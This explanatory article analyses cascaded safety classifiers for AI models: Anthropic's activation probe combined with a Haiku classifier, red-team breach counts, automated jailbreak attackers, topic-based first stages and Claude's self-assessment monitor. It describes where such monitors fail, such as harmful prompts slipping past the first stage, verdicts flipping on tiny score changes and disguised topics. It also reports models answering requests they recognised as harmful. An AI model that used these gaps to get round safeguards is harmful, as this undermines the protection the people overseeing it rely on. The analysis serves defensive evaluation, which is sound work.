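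Training was also difficult because each exchange had a single label, even if it began with an innocent chemistry question and became dangerous later. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the innocent opening. The team instead weighted each token's error in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit, so a token with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

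A probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack Anthropic's systems. It did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless science questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

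Suppose the probe gives a logit of 1.0 and the classifier gives −1.5. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, the final logit is 0.55 − 0.675 = −0.125, a score of 0.47. This is below a final threshold of 0.5, so the user gets an answer. If the classifier had given −1.2, the final logit would have been 0.01 and the system would have refused. The higher the probe's logit, the lower the classifier's must be to prevent a refusal. With a probe logit of 4, the classifier's would have to be below about −4.9.

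Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in shadow mode, meaning it recorded verdicts without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe escalated about 550 and the whole system would have refused 5, so more than 99% of the escalated queries would have gone through. The table compares the system with three others the team tested and shows how much computing power each uses relative to the oldest.

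| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Running the Haiku classifier on 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it cuts its computation by a factor of 18. Cascading saved much less in the system that used two language models. Its first stage used a third as much computation per prompt as its second and had to read everything, so it accounted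 for 77% of the total. A newer second-stage classifier alone had already cut computation to a third, so the other changes reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

The refusal rate is less impressive than the announcement suggests. The 87% drop Anthropic reports compares 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first generation. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries in the announcement, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If some of those refusals were correct, the rate for harmless queries was lower.

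People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious breach, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break by hand, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the other cascade. At the other cascade's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, and one or none about half the time.

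Attacks also take less effort now than they did then. Anthropic later built an automated attacker and compared it with the people who tried to break its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

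### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

Two classifiers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each gives a harmful prompt a logit of 1.5 on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation σ of 1, and the threshold is at 0. Either classifier alone misses the prompt 6.7% of the time. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

standard deviation of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

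Averaging the two logits barely helps when the correlation is 0.9. The pair still misses 6.2%, compared with 3.1% when the correlation is 0.3.

Cunningham's team found this pattern in its attack data. The Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of a smaller language model. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two language models helped only modestly. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads the protected model's activations, while the other two read the text.

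The team chose the weights for each pair on the same data it used to report the results, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

### Two boundaries instead of one

A cascade has a boundary at each stage, and a harmful prompt needs to get past only one of them. If the first stage doesn't flag a prompt, the better classifier never checks it. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful prompts and the second would catch 95%. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. If the second stage would also miss everything the first misses, the cascade catches 95%, the most it can. Shared mistakes therefore do slightly less damage to a cascade than independent ones, though they weaken an ensemble.

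The usual remedy is to set the first threshold very low. This is practical because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computation and the user never notices it. Raising the first stage's catch rate from 98% to 99.5% would raise the overall catch rate to 94.5%, but it would also send more prompts to the second stage. For the cascade of two language models, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

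The first boundary can also change the verdict abruptly. Suppose the probe escalates at a logit of −1 or above, and the Haiku classifier would give a certain prompt a logit of 6. If the probe gives −1.00, the final logit is 2.15 and the system refuses with a score of 0.90. If a rounding error or a changed comma brings the probe to −1.01, the prompt is not escalated and the user gets a full answer, although neither classifier's assessment has meaningfully changed.

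### First stages that look for topics

OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast first classifier that "determines whether or not the content is related to biology." A second classifier, which takes more compute, runs only if it is. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get harmful answers.

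A topic filter flags both a school question about cells and a request for help with a pathogen as biology. This is easier than separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, so fewer dangerous prompts should end up close to the filter's boundary. But the filter sends all harmless biology questions, including homework, to the second stage, and it fails if someone disguises the subject. Neither company has published a comparison, so it's unclear which design catches more harm for the same money.

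*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes ROUTE-GUARD, a research system that also sorts prompts before judging them. Its first stage sends each input to a guard trained for that type of threat. No general guard judges the input first, so this isn't a second look. An input sent to the wrong specialist may get a worse judgment than a general guard would have given it.

### Who should take the second look

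A stronger classifier is the obvious choice for a busy service because it can return a result before the user notices a delay. But it usually receives the same text as the first classifier, so it can't resolve the ambiguity in "Which windows do burglars try first?" or in most prompts that Qwen3Guard would label "controversial". For these prompts, the operator can learn more by asking the user to clarify or checking who holds the account.

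A weaker fallback model, like the one that answers flagged requests to Fable 5, limits what anyone can get, so the system doesn't need to know who is asking. Requests don't get a second look, so there is no need for a reviewer and no queue. Honest users lose some quality, but far less than they would with a refusal. In independent tests reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and much lower when refusals counted as failures.

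Human reviewers can weigh context and notice when the policy itself is at fault, but they are slow. Suppose a service gets a million prompts a day and escalates 5.5% of them, or 55,000. At one minute per prompt, reading them would take about 115 people working eight-hour days. Reading only the 500 prompts that a system like Anthropic's would finally refuse would take about one person. Human review therefore makes sense at the end of a cascade, for appeals and for decisions about accounts.

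Anthropic used people this way after discovering that contractors had been working without its biological weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the messages and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. As with any cascade, reading the flagged transcripts could not reveal dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 had overlooked, though reading a random sample of unflagged ones could have.

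Privacy rules can prevent human review, and some business customers pay for services in which no employee may read their prompts. Faulkner's team tested a checker that saw only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each text. It changed accuracy by between −0.5 and 3.1 percentage points compared with relying on the guard alone, which is too little to replace a human reader.

The protected model can also judge its own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system called self-assessment, for which Anthropic published results in October 2026. After each answer, Claude writes a short hidden note on whether the conversation involved possible harm, what kind, how urgent it is and whether Claude refused. The system has run on a large share of traffic since June. On Fable 5, it identified 78% of the potentially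 harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier. If that classifier finds only 90% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds none of the others, self-assessment catches 70% of harmful conversations. The 1% false positive rate is also high for a system that runs on so much traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the 1% applies to harmless conversations, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Self-assessment is therefore better used as the first stage of an offline cascade than on its own.

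Asking a model whether the answer it just gave was harmful could catch some mistakes, because models sometimes answer requests they are able to recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that this happens often. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful when asked, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models date from early 2025 or before. The check would work less well against someone who had persuaded the model that the request was innocent, and Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss people who deliberately evade its safeguards.

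Like other offline monitoring, self-assessment comes too late to stop the answer it evaluates, and for now it blocks nothing. The delay matters a great deal if a user needs only one answer, but little if they need dozens over several weeks, since the operator can close the account along the way.
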